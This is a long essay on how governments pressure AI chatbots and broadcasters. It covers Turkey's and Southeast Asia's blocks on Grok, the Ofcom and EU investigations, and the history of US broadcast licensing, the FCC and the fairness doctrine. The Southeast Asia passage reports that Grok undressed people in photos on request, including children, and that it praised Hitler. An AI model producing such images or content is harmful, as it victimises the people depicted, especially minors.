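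It is unclear whether xAI changed Grok because of Turkey. Balkan Insight's *Turkish Court Orders Block on X's Grok for Insulting Leaders* quotes a statement from X saying that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts" and was training the model to seek the truth. Grok had also praised Hitler that week, and the statement fits that better than jokes about Erdoğan.

Turkey issued a second order in September 2025, this time to block Grok's whole account on X, citing national security and public order. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported that nobody had yet applied the order and that people in Turkey could still see the account.

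### Blocks in Southeast Asia

Around the end of 2025, X users found that Grok would, on request, edit photographs to undress the people in them, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok made at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Governments on three continents reacted within weeks, so their methods can be compared more directly than usual.

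Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok altogether, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (12 January 2026). Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the aim was to protect women, children and the public from fake pornography. *Indonesia is Able to Use Grok Again* (IBTimes UK) reports that Indonesian officials relied on the country's strict laws against pornography and child exploitation. The Philippines also blocked the service.

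The blocks soon produced concessions. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access by late January. Indonesia followed at the start of February, after X gave "a written commitment containing concrete steps" to prevent misuse. Indonesian officials said they would suspend Grok again if they found violations. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* also reports that xAI promised the Philippines a version of Grok modified for the local market, with "total exclusion of pornographic content".

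That promise went well beyond the original complaint. Fake nude pictures of real people harm someone in almost any country, but a ban on all pornography reflects a particular country's morals. The Philippines apparently got the promise by negotiating with one company, without passing a new AI law. A ministry could get a promise about how a model answers political questions in the same way, and users might never learn what the company had agreed to.

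### Investigations in Britain and the EU

British and European regulators responded to the same images with investigations, which are slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act of 2023. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images on its platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

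Besides relying on what X told it, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices to study X and Grok (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Meanwhile, X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. That would make misuse rarer and offenders easier to trace, but it would not by itself stop a subscriber from making the images.

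Ofcom found that some unverified accounts on X could access pornography meant for adults, and X fixed the fault immediately. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had still made no findings about the images that started the investigation.

Ofcom (2026) also explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The Act regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not apply at all to a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search several websites and cannot make pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the standalone Grok app creates illegal images, though it could investigate the same model's pictures on X. The Act also does little to regulate political answers, since Ofcom has no power over a private conversation about immigration with such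 a chatbot.

The European Commission opened its own case under the DSA on 26 January. It will examine whether X assessed Grok's risks, reduced them, and submitted a special report before adding Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has produced three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

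One weakness of making companies assess themselves is that they decide what to include. X left Grok, the product that caused the scandal, out of its reports. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and wants the Commission to say so clearly. OpenAI will face a similar choice about ChatGPT's chat function when it writes its first assessment.

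The EU case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, which is not unusual. That same day, the European Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. Meta may now read the file and reply, and a fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

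Vergnolle asks what regulators can hope to achieve over disputed content if they cannot enforce the law on images that are almost certainly illegal. American officials are also pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less. Vergnolle's worry is fair, but much of the delay comes from procedures that protect the company. Ofcom and the Commission both have to show X their evidence and hear its answer before they can punish it. Indonesia got a written promise in about three weeks by cutting off everyone in the country who used Grok, including people who had done nothing wrong. Many people would accept that for sexual images of children, but the slower procedure would matter much more if the complaint were about a chatbot's opinion of the government.

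### Models built to agree with the state

A government can also try to obtain a model that is aligned with its politics from the start. Ball and Hackemann mention reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models aligned with the government's agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They do not say which country did which. This matters because a rule can bind every developer in a market, but people can ignore a state-built model if they have a better one. The reports are therefore better evidence of what these governments want than of what they have achieved.

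A government that builds its own model doesn't have to check someone else's, because its own staff can choose the training data and write the instructions. But to make people use it, the government might also have to block rival models, as China does. Some rulers may get a little protection without building a model or blocking others, because the Oversight Board found that American models tended not to criticise them.

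### Who demands what, and who checks

The table sorts these measures by the four kinds of demand, with China and the United States added for comparison. The DSA fits the categories least well because it requires companies both to report on risks and to reduce them, which may mean excluding content. None of the European, Indian, British, Turkish or Southeast Asian measures demands balance. The EU's media pluralism requirement comes closest, but under it OpenAI must consider its effect on publishers and need not give both sides of an argument.

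| Demand | Measure | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Turkey: insults to the president | Prosecutors and courts | Blocked posts or accounts |
| Exclude | Indonesia and Malaysia: sexual images made by Grok | Ministry or communications regulator | Blocked service |
| Exclude | Britain: illegal content on platforms | The company, then Ofcom | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
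| Exclude | EU AI Act: intimate images without consent | AI Office and national authorities | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Exclude and disclose | India: unlawful or unlabelled synthetic media | The platform, then the authorities | Loss of safe harbour |
| Disclose and reduce risk | EU DSA: risks to elections, minors and others | The company and its auditors, then the Commission | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
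| Disclose | EU AI Act: labels and training summaries | AI Office and national authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Include and exclude | China: "core socialist values" and listed risks | The company, then the CAC | Refused filing or suspended service |
| Balance | United States: "ideological neutrality" in federal purchases | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract |

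## How did broadcast licensing give the state a say over content?

The American broadcasting regulator can consider a station's past programmes when deciding whether to renew its licence, although it is not allowed to censor them. It has seldom needed to refuse renewal, because owners tended to change their programmes once they sensed that officials were displeased.

### Two instructions in one Act

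In the mid-1920s, the secretary of commerce issued radio licences, but a federal court ruled that the secretary could not add conditions to them. According to the Federal Judicial Center, stations then ignored the frequencies, power limits and hours on their licences, causing interference. The Radio Act of 1927 moved licensing to the Federal Radio Commission, which could license a station for up to three years if it met the public interest standard. The FCC inherited that standard along with a ban on censorship. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, points out that the ban also covers any "regulation or condition" that interferes with free speech on the air.

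Good frequencies were scarce, so the commission had to choose between stations, and comparing their programmes was an obvious way to do it. In 1928 it told 164 stations that it had not found that renewing their licences would serve the public interest. Many small independent and educational stations disappeared in these years, according to Revolutions in Communication.

The commission also had political preferences. Samples and Matzko report that it called WEVD, a Socialist Party station, and WCFL, owned by Chicago's trade unions, "propaganda" stations that served a narrow interest. Both survived after well-connected supporters protested. In 1933 two Chicago stations lost their frequency to one in Gary, Indiana. The commission wanted to spread stations more evenly across the country, but it also liked the Gary station's programmes for immigrants, which stressed loyalty to the nation and "American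 ideals".

### The doctor and the minister

John Brinkley ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, where he claimed to cure infertility by implanting goat glands in his patients. He also controlled a radio station, KFKB, and an association of druggists who sold his medicines. For three half-hour periods a day, he read out listeners' letters, diagnosed people he had never met and told them which of his numbered remedies to buy. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and recommended his own products to 34 of them. His hospital and druggists supplied about 91% of the station's income that spring.

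The commission refused to renew KFKB's licence, and Brinkley complained of censorship. In *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the complaint. The court reasoned that censorship meant examining a broadcast before its release, whereas the commission had merely taken note of Brinkley's "past conduct". It also said that Brinkley had to prove that renewing the licence would serve the public.

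Under that definition, a station owner was free to broadcast anything, even if he could later lose the station for it. Unlike an American licence renewal, China's filing test would count as censorship even under this narrow definition, because it takes place before a model is released.

Few people would now defend prescribing by radio, and the commission could have relied on the danger to patients alone. But the court also said the broadcast band had no room for "every business or school of thought", which invited the commission to decide which schools of thought deserved a place.

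Robert Shuler's case was more political. Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station, KGEF, to attack corruption, gangsters and the Catholic Church. Samples and Matzko credit his broadcasts with forcing out the district attorney, who later went to prison for bribery, and the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix. When KGEF's licence came up for renewal in 1930, Nix volunteered to represent the complainant. The commission held the hearing in Los Angeles instead of Washington and let Nix question the witnesses, many of whom Shuler had criticised on the air.

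The commission's own examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewing the station's licence. Shuler spoke for only about three of its 23 hours a week, and most of the rest went to groups such as the Boy Scouts. The commission overruled the examiner, citing among other reasons Shuler's attacks on Catholics, his "sensational" style and his two convictions for trying to obstruct justice in radio talks. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932), reasoning that the government could decline to renew the licence of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter".

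Yet a jury had already cleared Shuler when the former mayor sued him for defamation. In a libel suit, the accusers had to prove their case, but at a renewal hearing Shuler had to prove that his broadcasts served the public. Newspapers were also much better protected from the state. Four months after the KFKB decision, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that officials had used to close a newspaper for what it had already printed. Samples and Matzko oppose this kind of regulation and tell Shuler's story sympathetically, but the facts they cite would trouble most people, including those who disliked his sermons.

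### No opinions, then better programmes

The FCC could also change a station's behaviour while renewing its licence. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) reprints the Mayflower decision of January 1941. The case began when a company called Mayflower applied for the frequency of WAAB, a Boston station that had broadcast editorials supporting political candidates and taking sides in public controversies. The FCC declared that a broadcaster could not be an advocate. It rejected Mayflower's application and renewed WAAB's licence, but only after the station gave assurances that its editorials had stopped and would not return.

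The FCC did not punish WAAB, but its decision barred the station from broadcasting its owner's opinions, and every other station could read that decision. The case was the basis for a rule against owners expressing opinions that lasted eight years, until the FCC reversed the decision in 1949 and allowed editorials under what became the fairness doctrine.

The Supreme Court strengthened the FCC's position in 1943 by upholding its rules on contracts between stations and networks. Under the ruling, the FCC could consider much more than radio interference when judging the "public interest". It could even count conduct that amounted to an antitrust violation against an applicant whom no court had convicted.

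In March 1946 the FCC published a report on broadcasters' public service duties, known as the Blue Book after its cover. The Blue Book tried to set out what the FCC wanted from programmes, and compared what stations had promised in their applications with what they broadcast. When deciding whether to renew a station's licence, the FCC would look at four things: programmes without sponsors, local live programmes, discussion of public issues, and whether the station carried too much advertising.

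The Blue Book's demands favoured no party, and listeners tired of advertising might have welcomed them. The FCC could also judge stations by their own promises, which were a firmer standard than its taste. But broadcasters denounced the Blue Book as government control of programmes, and the FCC never took away a station's licence for failing to meet it. Stations learned which kinds of programme looked good on an application, though the FCC was reluctant to check whether the programmes were any good.

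### The station that ignored half its audience

The best argument for licensing is the case of WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45% of the people in its area were black. In the 1950s and 1960s the station promoted segregation, gave its opponents little or no airtime and sometimes cut off network programmes about civil rights, once blaming "cable trouble". The United Church of Christ trained volunteers to monitor a week of WLBT's programmes. When the station's licence came up for renewal in 1964, the church and two local black leaders asked the FCC to refuse.

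The FCC would not treat the objectors as parties to the case. Until then it had allowed objections only from those whose signal the station interfered with and those it harmed financially, usually rival broadcasters, so viewers had no standing. The FCC criticised WLBT but renewed its licence for a year.

In March 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could object to the licence renewal, since the licence was meant to serve them. The FCC then held a hearing and renewed the licence again. In 1969 the court found that the FCC had treated the citizens with hostility and cancelled the renewal itself. Lamar Life, the insurance company that owned the station, gave up control in 1971.

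No private remedy would have worked as well. Black viewers in Jackson could not easily have bought the station or started another, and advertisers had no obvious reason to punish it. The public interest standard gave viewers a legal argument that a purely private owner could have ignored. But using it took seven years, two court victories and the help of a national church, and the regulator sided with the station twice. Licensing protected the public here mainly because the courts let the public overturn the regulator's decisions.

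### Regulation by raised eyebrow

Cases like these are rare. Stuart Benjamin, a law professor who has advised the FCC, says in Duke Law's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025) that the FCC has revoked licences or refused renewals and transfers only a handful of times in the past 25 years. Those few cases involved egregious breaches of objective rules, such as an owner who lied to the FCC about a fraud conviction. The United States has more than 15,000 radio and television stations, and a licence usually lasts eight years, so the FCC must have renewed tens of thousands of licences in that time.

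The FCC has shown the same restraint over news distortion, the deliberate falsifying of news. Benjamin knows of one case since 1982 in which it applied its news distortion policy. Programme-makers had attached incendiary devices to a truck's petrol tank for a programme about the supposedly dangerous tank. The FCC sent a letter of admonishment, which did not affect the station's licence renewal.

A small risk can change what a station broadcasts if the loss would be large enough. Suppose a licence is worth $200 million and a controversial programme adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing it. The expected cost is $1 million before legal fees, and few single programmes earn that much. In *An Economic Theory of Censorship Revisited*, Sidak describes how the state creates a valuable privilege, then obtains concessions, including control over content, by threatening to reduce the privilege's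 value.

An agency that holds a station's licence can threaten the station very subtly. Lawyers call this form of jawboning regulation by "raised eyebrow", and the D.C. Circuit described its methods in a 2001 opinion that FIRE quotes. An official gives a speech, opens an inquiry, or forwards a viewer's complaint to the station and asks for a formal response. The court said an investigation is "almost guaranteed to induce the desired conduct".

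The Family Viewing Hour was a clear example. In 1974, as Congress demanded action on televised sex and violence, FCC chairman Richard Wiley met the heads of the three networks and urged them to keep such material out of the early evening. The industry's trade association then changed its code, and from September 1975 stations reserved the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it for programmes suitable for the whole family. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a comedy with many jokes about race and sex, to a later slot.

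Writers and producers sued, and in 1976 Judge Warren Ferguson ruled that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by pressing broadcasters into a policy it had no power to impose. In 1979 an appeals court set aside his ruling because the complaint should have gone to the FCC first. This left the agency to judge its own conduct, and in 1983 it decided that it had not coerced anyone.

Wiley's defenders could say that the networks agreed voluntarily, and many parents probably liked the result. Coercion is hard to prove, because when a broadcaster gives in to a hint, there is no order to appeal. India's short-lived permit rule for AI models left the same doubt about whether compliance was voluntary.

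### Could the market have allocated the airwaves?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that broadcasting did not need government licensing. He accepted that two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but pointed out that land, labour and steel are scarce too, and buyers obtain them by paying. He blamed the chaos of the 1920s on the fact that nobody owned the frequencies. Similar chaos would follow if nobody owned land, he argued, because one person would plant crops on a field and another would build a house on it.

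Coase's alternative was to define rights to frequencies and let people trade them. Suppose a frequency is worth $5 million to the station that holds it and $8 million to another station. Both gain from a sale at any price between the two, so the second station should end up with the frequency whoever held it first, provided bargaining costs little. Courts could settle disputes over interference as they settle disputes between neighbours. Nobody would need to judge whose programmes were better. Coase observed that Americans would never accept a federal commission that chose who could publish newspapers.

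Defenders of licensing reply that the public gets something in return for the privilege it grants broadcasters. In a Hoover Institution discussion, the law professor Eugene Volokh, who is no admirer of the system, gave the best version of this argument as it applies to elections. The law forbids nearly everyone to broadcast, he argued, so a candidate whom the local stations dislike can hand out leaflets but cannot start transmitting. The few licence holders should therefore treat candidates even-handedly. Benjamin answered by imagining a government that claimed to own all the country's steel, presumably to show that the state should not gain power over speech by first taking control of something speakers need.

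Coase was right about interference, since preventing it does not require anyone to judge programmes. His proposal does less for people like WLBT's black viewers, who would have had no say over a frequency that Lamar Life owned outright. But licensing did not reliably help outsiders either, as the loss of educational stations after 1928 shows. Krattenmaker and Powe (1994), in *Regulating Broadcast Programming*, conclude that content regulation "has failed miserably" and want broadcasting to follow the rules for print. Congress eventually adopted part of Coase's idea, and the FCC began auctioning frequencies in 1994, mostly for mobile phones, but broadcasters kept their public interest duties.

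### The FCC under Brendan Carr

From Ronald Reagan's presidency to Joe Biden's, the FCC mostly left programmes alone, apart from occasional campaigns against indecency. That changed in January 2025, when President Trump made Brendan Carr its chairman. Within days the FCC revived a complaint it had just dismissed, which accused CBS of news distortion in editing an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election.

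The complaint was weak by the FCC's own standards. The agency's policy requires outside evidence of deliberate falsification, such as instructions from managers, and FIRE found none in the complaint. In 1971 the FCC admitted that drawing a precise line of factual accuracy for journalists would be "unwise and probably impossible." The FTC faces much the same difficulty with chatbots. AEI's *When Anti-Press Ascendancy Meets FCC Public Interest Regulation* (2025) explains that Trump was also suing CBS over the interview under a state law against deceptive business practices.

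CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's permission to transfer its licences in a merger with Skydance. In July 2025, Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. Later that month the FCC approved the merger, after Skydance promised to offer a range of viewpoints in its programming, appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias, and have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The FCC might not have been able to order those changes, but it did not have to, because a company waiting to close a merger worth billions has a strong reason to accept such conditions.

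Carr used a similar approach against the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel in September 2025. After Kimmel joked about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said companies could act on Kimmel themselves or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", a remark ABC (2026) later quoted in court. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and wanted approval to buy a rival, Tegna, said it would stop carrying the show. ABC then suspended it for several days. Benjamin notes that the FCC had never treated a programme like Kimmel's as news, so its news-distortion policy probably didn't apply.

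The FCC later approved Nexstar's purchase. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, complained in *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026) that clearance, approval and closing had all come on the same day. She is not a neutral source, but a federal court did halt the merger in April 2026.

### Talk shows and equal time

The equal-time rule, unlike the news-distortion policy, is set by an Act of Congress. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to rivals who ask for it, but genuine news programmes and news interviews are exempt. Under Reagan, the FCC could not repeal the rule, so it widened the exemption. It extended the exemption to Phil Donahue's talk show in 1984, and later to Jerry Springer, *The Tonight Show* and, in 2003, Howard Stern's often lewd radio programme.

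A show had to meet three conditions: it had to be regularly scheduled, its producers had to control it, and they had to choose guests for their newsworthiness and not to help or harm a candidate. Only the last condition was demanding, and the FCC almost always gave producers the benefit of the doubt on it.

In January 2026 the FCC issued guidance warning daytime and late-night talk shows not to assume that they were exempt from the equal-time rule. It then investigated *The View*, an ABC talk show, for interviewing James Talarico. Stephen Colbert's interview with Talarico ended up on YouTube, although the FCC had issued no order against CBS, his network. According to Benjamin, CBS had not forbidden Colbert to broadcast the interview, but he would also have had to offer time to two rivals, and the show would then have spent three times as long on a Texas primary as it wanted to.

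Carr can fairly say that he is enforcing a statute, and some of the old exemptions were very generous. But stations had relied on them for twenty years or more, and the new reading came in an election year. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026) goes further and argues that the statute itself is unconstitutional because it regulates speech by its content and depends on a mistaken idea of scarcity.

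### The early review of ABC

On 27 April 2026 Trump called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within thirty days, although none of the licences was due for review until October 2028. The FCC said it was investigating whether the DEI policies of Disney, ABC's owner, had broken rules against discrimination. It relied on a rule that lets it demand an application "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation", according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*.

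Once the review was open, others could object too. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that a coalition of conservative groups asked the FCC to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged bias. The coalition was using the right to object, which WLBT's viewers had won sixty years earlier.

Disney sued in August. The FCC replied that only appeals courts may review its orders, and that an injunction would "only hobble" a serious inquiry into discrimination, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. The FCC had some basis for calling the inquiry serious, since Carr had written to Disney about DEI in March 2025, more than a year before the order. But the decision to escalate a genuine investigation can still be retaliatory.

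Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licenses on 25 November 2026 and refused to dismiss the lawsuit. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found it was "no coincidence" that the order came the day after Trump's criticism (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The ruling is preliminary, and Butts reports that the FCC will appeal (2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

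The injunction also came seven months after the order and three weeks after the midterm elections. At an October hearing, ABC's lawyer compared the review to a looming guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026). ABC had an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the network can count any stories it dropped. If the claim is true, though, the review had much of its effect on ABC's coverage before the judge stopped it.

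### Why restraint could end so quickly

Benjamin's *Making Broadcast Content Regulation Aggressive Again* (2026) argues that presidents and FCC chairmen of both parties had chosen to restrain the agency. The law had hardly changed, since the public interest standard remained in force, as did the Supreme Court decisions that give broadcasters weaker protection than newspapers. The restraint ended, he explains in a passage reproduced by the Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, because Trump took more interest in broadcast content than any president since Reagan, controlled the executive branch more tightly, and could expect the Supreme Court to let him control supposedly independent agencies such as the FCC.

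The Federalist Society's *Expression Over Radio Waves Is Not Exempt from the First Amendment* agrees that current law permits Carr's assertive use of his powers, but argues that the law is wrong. AliKhan's ruling does not necessarily contradict this, because a regulator may have the power to review a licence and still break the law by using that power to punish criticism of the president.

Benjamin doubts that lawsuits will be enough. In a passage reproduced in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he warns about limits on who can sue and about "intermediaries' misaligned incentives". The comedian or journalist who loses airtime may have no right to challenge the FCC, and the company that does have the right may prefer to keep the government happy. A president who publicly attacks his critics may not need to threaten them.

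ABC's victory shows that he may be too pessimistic about the courts, at least when officials act as openly as they did in April 2026. His point about incentives fits the evidence better. Disney suspended Kimmel in autumn 2025 when Carr merely hinted at trouble, and went to court only after the FCC put eight of its licences under review. Paramount, which wanted its merger approved, paid to settle a lawsuit that many lawyers thought it would win.

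## What was the fairness doctrine, and did it work?

From 1949 to 1987, the FCC's fairness doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to air opposing views. The FCC seldom ruled against a station, but the doctrine helped organised groups win free airtime. The doctrine also led some stations to avoid controversy, though nobody has reliably measured how many.

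### The two duties

The fairness doctrine began in 1949, when the FCC reversed its Mayflower decision and let station owners broadcast their opinions again, but gave them two duties in return. Stations had to devote "a reasonable portion of broadcast time" to controversial issues of public importance and make room for "contrasting viewpoints held by responsible elements" (quoted in Myerson, 2023, *Fairness Deregulated*).

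Under the second duty, the station still chose the issues, the speakers and the format, and it did not have to give each side equal time. It could answer Monday's programme with another one on Thursday. But a station that sold time to one side of a dispute and had no plans to cover the other had to air the other side free if nobody would pay, under a 1963 ruling described in the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985).

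In 1967 the FCC added two stricter rules. If a programme on a controversial issue attacked someone's honesty or character, the station had to notify that person within a week and offer time to reply. If a station endorsed a candidate, it had to make the same offer to the candidate's rivals. These rules left stations much less discretion, because a particular person could now claim the time.

### From complaint to ruling

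The FCC did not monitor programmes for fairness, so a case began only when somebody complained, first to the station and then to the FCC. Rowan (1984), in *Broadcast Fairness*, traced how the agency handled these letters. Clerks logged each one and passed it to a branch with four staff lawyers. About half went into a file marked "No Response Necessary". About half of the rest were answered with a five-page form listing what a valid complaint had to contain.

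The complainant had to name the station, date and time, summarise the views broadcast, and explain why the issue was controversial and important. The hardest requirement was to give grounds for believing that the station had not aired other views anywhere in its programming, which a listener who had heard one unfair programme could hardly know. Most people who received the form never wrote again.

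If a complaint met these requirements, the staff asked the station to respond. The complainant could answer, the station could then reply, and the staff ruled based on these written submissions. The loser could appeal to the commissioners and then to the courts, but the commissioners upheld their staff in all 18 fairness appeals between 1979 and 1981. By then a case usually took more than a year.

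In fiscal 1980 the FCC received 10,301 fairness complaints and inquiries. It asked stations to respond in 28 cases and ruled against them in six. These totals understate how often the FCC acted on written complaints, because 80 to 90% of the complaints were phone calls, which it did not pursue without supporting documents. If 1,000 to 2,000 were letters, the FCC asked stations to respond to roughly 2% of them. The rate was somewhat higher in fiscal 1973, when the FCC asked for a response to 94 of about 2,400 complaints, or 4% (D.C. Circuit 1979).

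A station that lost a fairness complaint usually received a letter of admonishment or had to explain how it would restore balance. The FCC never fined anyone for an ordinary fairness violation. But a complaint could succeed without a formal finding. In spring 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, ran 135 advertisements for a California ballot measure to repeal rent control. When opponents complained, the FCC gave the station four days to respond and then rejected its answer. Less than three weeks after the FCC's first letter, KKHI had given the opponents 42 free spots.

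Winning a ruling did not guarantee a reply, either. A Texas station, KLRN, broadcast a half-hour programme defending its own managers, and in May 1980 the FCC found a violation. The station offered its critics airtime, but they would not appear unless the managers took questions, and the managers refused. The FCC told the complainant to accept the offer or drop the matter.

### The Red Lion case

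In November 1964 WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute talk by the right-wing evangelist Billy James Hargis. He attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. According to *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025), Hargis alleged that Cook had Communist connections. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ruled that the station had broken the doctrine, and its owner sued, claiming a First Amendment right to decide what to broadcast.

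In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FCC and upheld the two 1967 rules. It reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. The broadcasters had warned that stations would drop controversial subjects rather than give away airtime. The Court called this speculative, relying on the FCC's assurance that it was not happening. But it agreed to reconsider if the doctrine turned out to have "the net effect of reducing rather than enhancing" coverage. The justices did not know that political operatives had been organising complaints against hostile broadcasters.

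Five years later the Court took the same danger much more seriously when it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. It did so partly because editors might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". Station managers had at least as much reason to avoid controversy, since they could not add airtime for replies the way a newspaper could add pages.

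### Cigarettes and other products

In 1967 the FCC extended the doctrine to cigarette advertising. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, had complained that cigarette advertisements on a CBS station made smoking look attractive without mentioning the risks. The FCC agreed that such advertisements took one side of a controversial issue and told stations to give significant time to the other side. Stations then ran anti-smoking messages as well as the advertisements until a federal law took cigarette commercials off the air in 1971.

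The principle was hard to confine to cigarettes. Hazlett and Sosa (1998) report in *"Chilling" the Internet?* that people invoked the doctrine against advertisements for snowmobiles, trash compactors and toothpaste. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wanted to answer commercials for large cars and leaded petrol. Almost any product harms somebody, so a consistent rule would have given critics a right to reply to most of the advertising that paid for American broadcasting. The FCC eventually decided that ordinary commercials created no right of reply, according to *Revolutions in Communication*.

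The doctrine also let tobacco companies answer news reports about smoking and cancer by denying any meaningful link, as Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy, points out in *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020). A rule that requires only that both sides be heard will help whichever side is missing, even if that side is wrong.

### The station that lost its licence

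The FCC let a group led by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire take over WXUR, a radio station in the town of Media, near Philadelphia, only after the group promised to obey the doctrine. The station then broadcast hours of right-wing talk. In one exchange that Rowan reprints, a caller blamed obscenity in the mail on "the Jewish people" and the host heartily agreed.

When the licence came up for renewal, the FCC's hearing examiner recommended granting it. He found it "almost inconceivable that any station could have broadcast more variegated opinions" on so many issues. The commissioners overruled him in 1970, as their predecessors had overruled the examiner in Robert Shuler's case. They found that opponents had been able to speak only "in an antagonistic setting", and that the owners had misled the FCC about their intentions. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision because of the deception,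 not the fairness doctrine.

Accounts of WXUR conflict. Rowan writes that the station blatantly excluded opposing views, while Chief Judge David Bazelon, who dissented, wrote that it had never refused to let opponents on. The FCC found that it had aired some opposing views, but too few and on unfair terms. Whichever account is right, WXUR broadcast far more political argument than a typical station. It would probably have kept its licence if it had played music all day and aired an occasional panel discussion.

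### Why silence was safe

The FCC enforced the two duties very unequally. It found a station in breach of the duty to cover issues only once, in 1976, after Patsy Mink, a member of Congress, complained that a West Virginia radio station had ignored the debate over strip mining. In every other case it presumed the station had complied, and a few programmes on public affairs were enough to satisfy it. But the duty to air contrasting views applied as soon as a station broadcast one side of any controversial issue of public importance, including issues it had been free to ignore. Nearly all complaints concerned this duty.

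A station therefore took some risk each time it aired a controversial programme beyond the minimum, and almost none if it left the programme out. Rowan observes that the rules were not very burdensome for a station with bland programmes, a docile news department and no political advertising. The manager of one prosperous television station told a congressman, "We operate very well under its provisions. We like it."

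The FCC could have enforced the duty to cover controversial issues more strictly. It rejected this option in 1985 because officials would have had to decide which stories a station should cover, and could have abused that power. China's regulator, by contrast, requires chatbots to answer some political questions. The American procurement rules for AI do not, so a vendor worried about the neutrality principle could make its model decline political questions.

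### The FCC's case for a chilling effect

In 1974 the FCC found "no credible evidence" that the fairness doctrine had a chilling effect. By 1985 President Reagan's appointees ran the agency, and its chairman, Mark Fowler, wanted to deregulate broadcasting. That year the FCC concluded that the chilling effect was pervasive.

Defending against a fairness complaint could be expensive, even for a station that won. Somebody accused KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, of unfairly covering a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months, but by then it had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of its managers' and journalists' time. The city's three television stations together made a profit of about $494,000 in 1972, so the legal bill was about 12% of an average station's annual profit. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a prize-winning documentary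 on private pensions. The FCC initially ruled against the network, and the case ended only when a new pensions law made it moot.

Few complaints cost a station as much as the one against KREM-TV. If one letter in fifty led to an inquiry and every inquiry cost as much as KREM-TV's, the average legal cost per letter would have been $400, and most inquiries were probably cheaper. A large station could easily afford that for a programme it valued, but a small station might well have played records instead of a series that would attract angry letters and few advertisers.

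The FCC also collected stories of such decisions. A radio station in southern California dropped a series on religious cults, and a station in Pennsylvania dropped another on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith, because they feared the cost of complaints. One owner printed editorials in two newspapers but was reluctant to repeat them on the radio. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobby group, supplied 45 examples and a 1982 survey in which only 45% of responding stations had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years.

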